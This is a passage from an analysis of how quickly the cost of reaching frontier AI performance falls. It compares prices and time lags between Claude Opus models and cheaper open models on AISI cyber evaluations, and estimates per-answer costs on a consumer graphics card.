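|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, November 2025 | $12.50 | DeepSeek V4-Pro, April 2026 | $0.28 | 5 months | 5 months |
| Opus 4.6, February 2026 | $15.17 | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | $6.12 | 4 months | at least 5 months |

AISI used DeepSeek V4-Pro's price at the time it wrote, so if DeepSeek had cut the price since April, the five-month lag to under $1 could be as long as eight months. A cheaper closed model that AISI did not include might also have ended either lag sooner. The cost of reaching the Opus 4.6 level fell 2.5-fold in a little over four months, a rate of about 12-fold a year, close to the 13-fold average on Epoch AI's question-and-answer benchmarks.

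Savings were smaller on the long attacks. A run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, which got equally far almost seven months later, so the cost fell at a rate of about threefold a year. The run would have cost $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, but that model got less far than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months old and had not been at the cyber frontier.

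The consumer-card lag is closer to a price ceiling, but the cost per question depends on how much the owner uses the card. Suppose the $2,500 card lasts three years and writes 50 tokens a second. A 20,000-token answer takes about seven minutes. If the card runs day and night, that answer costs about one cent of the card's price and another cent or so of electricity. If the card runs two hours a day, the share of its price rises to about 13 cents, which exceeds a ten-cent ceiling even though the model still fits on the card.
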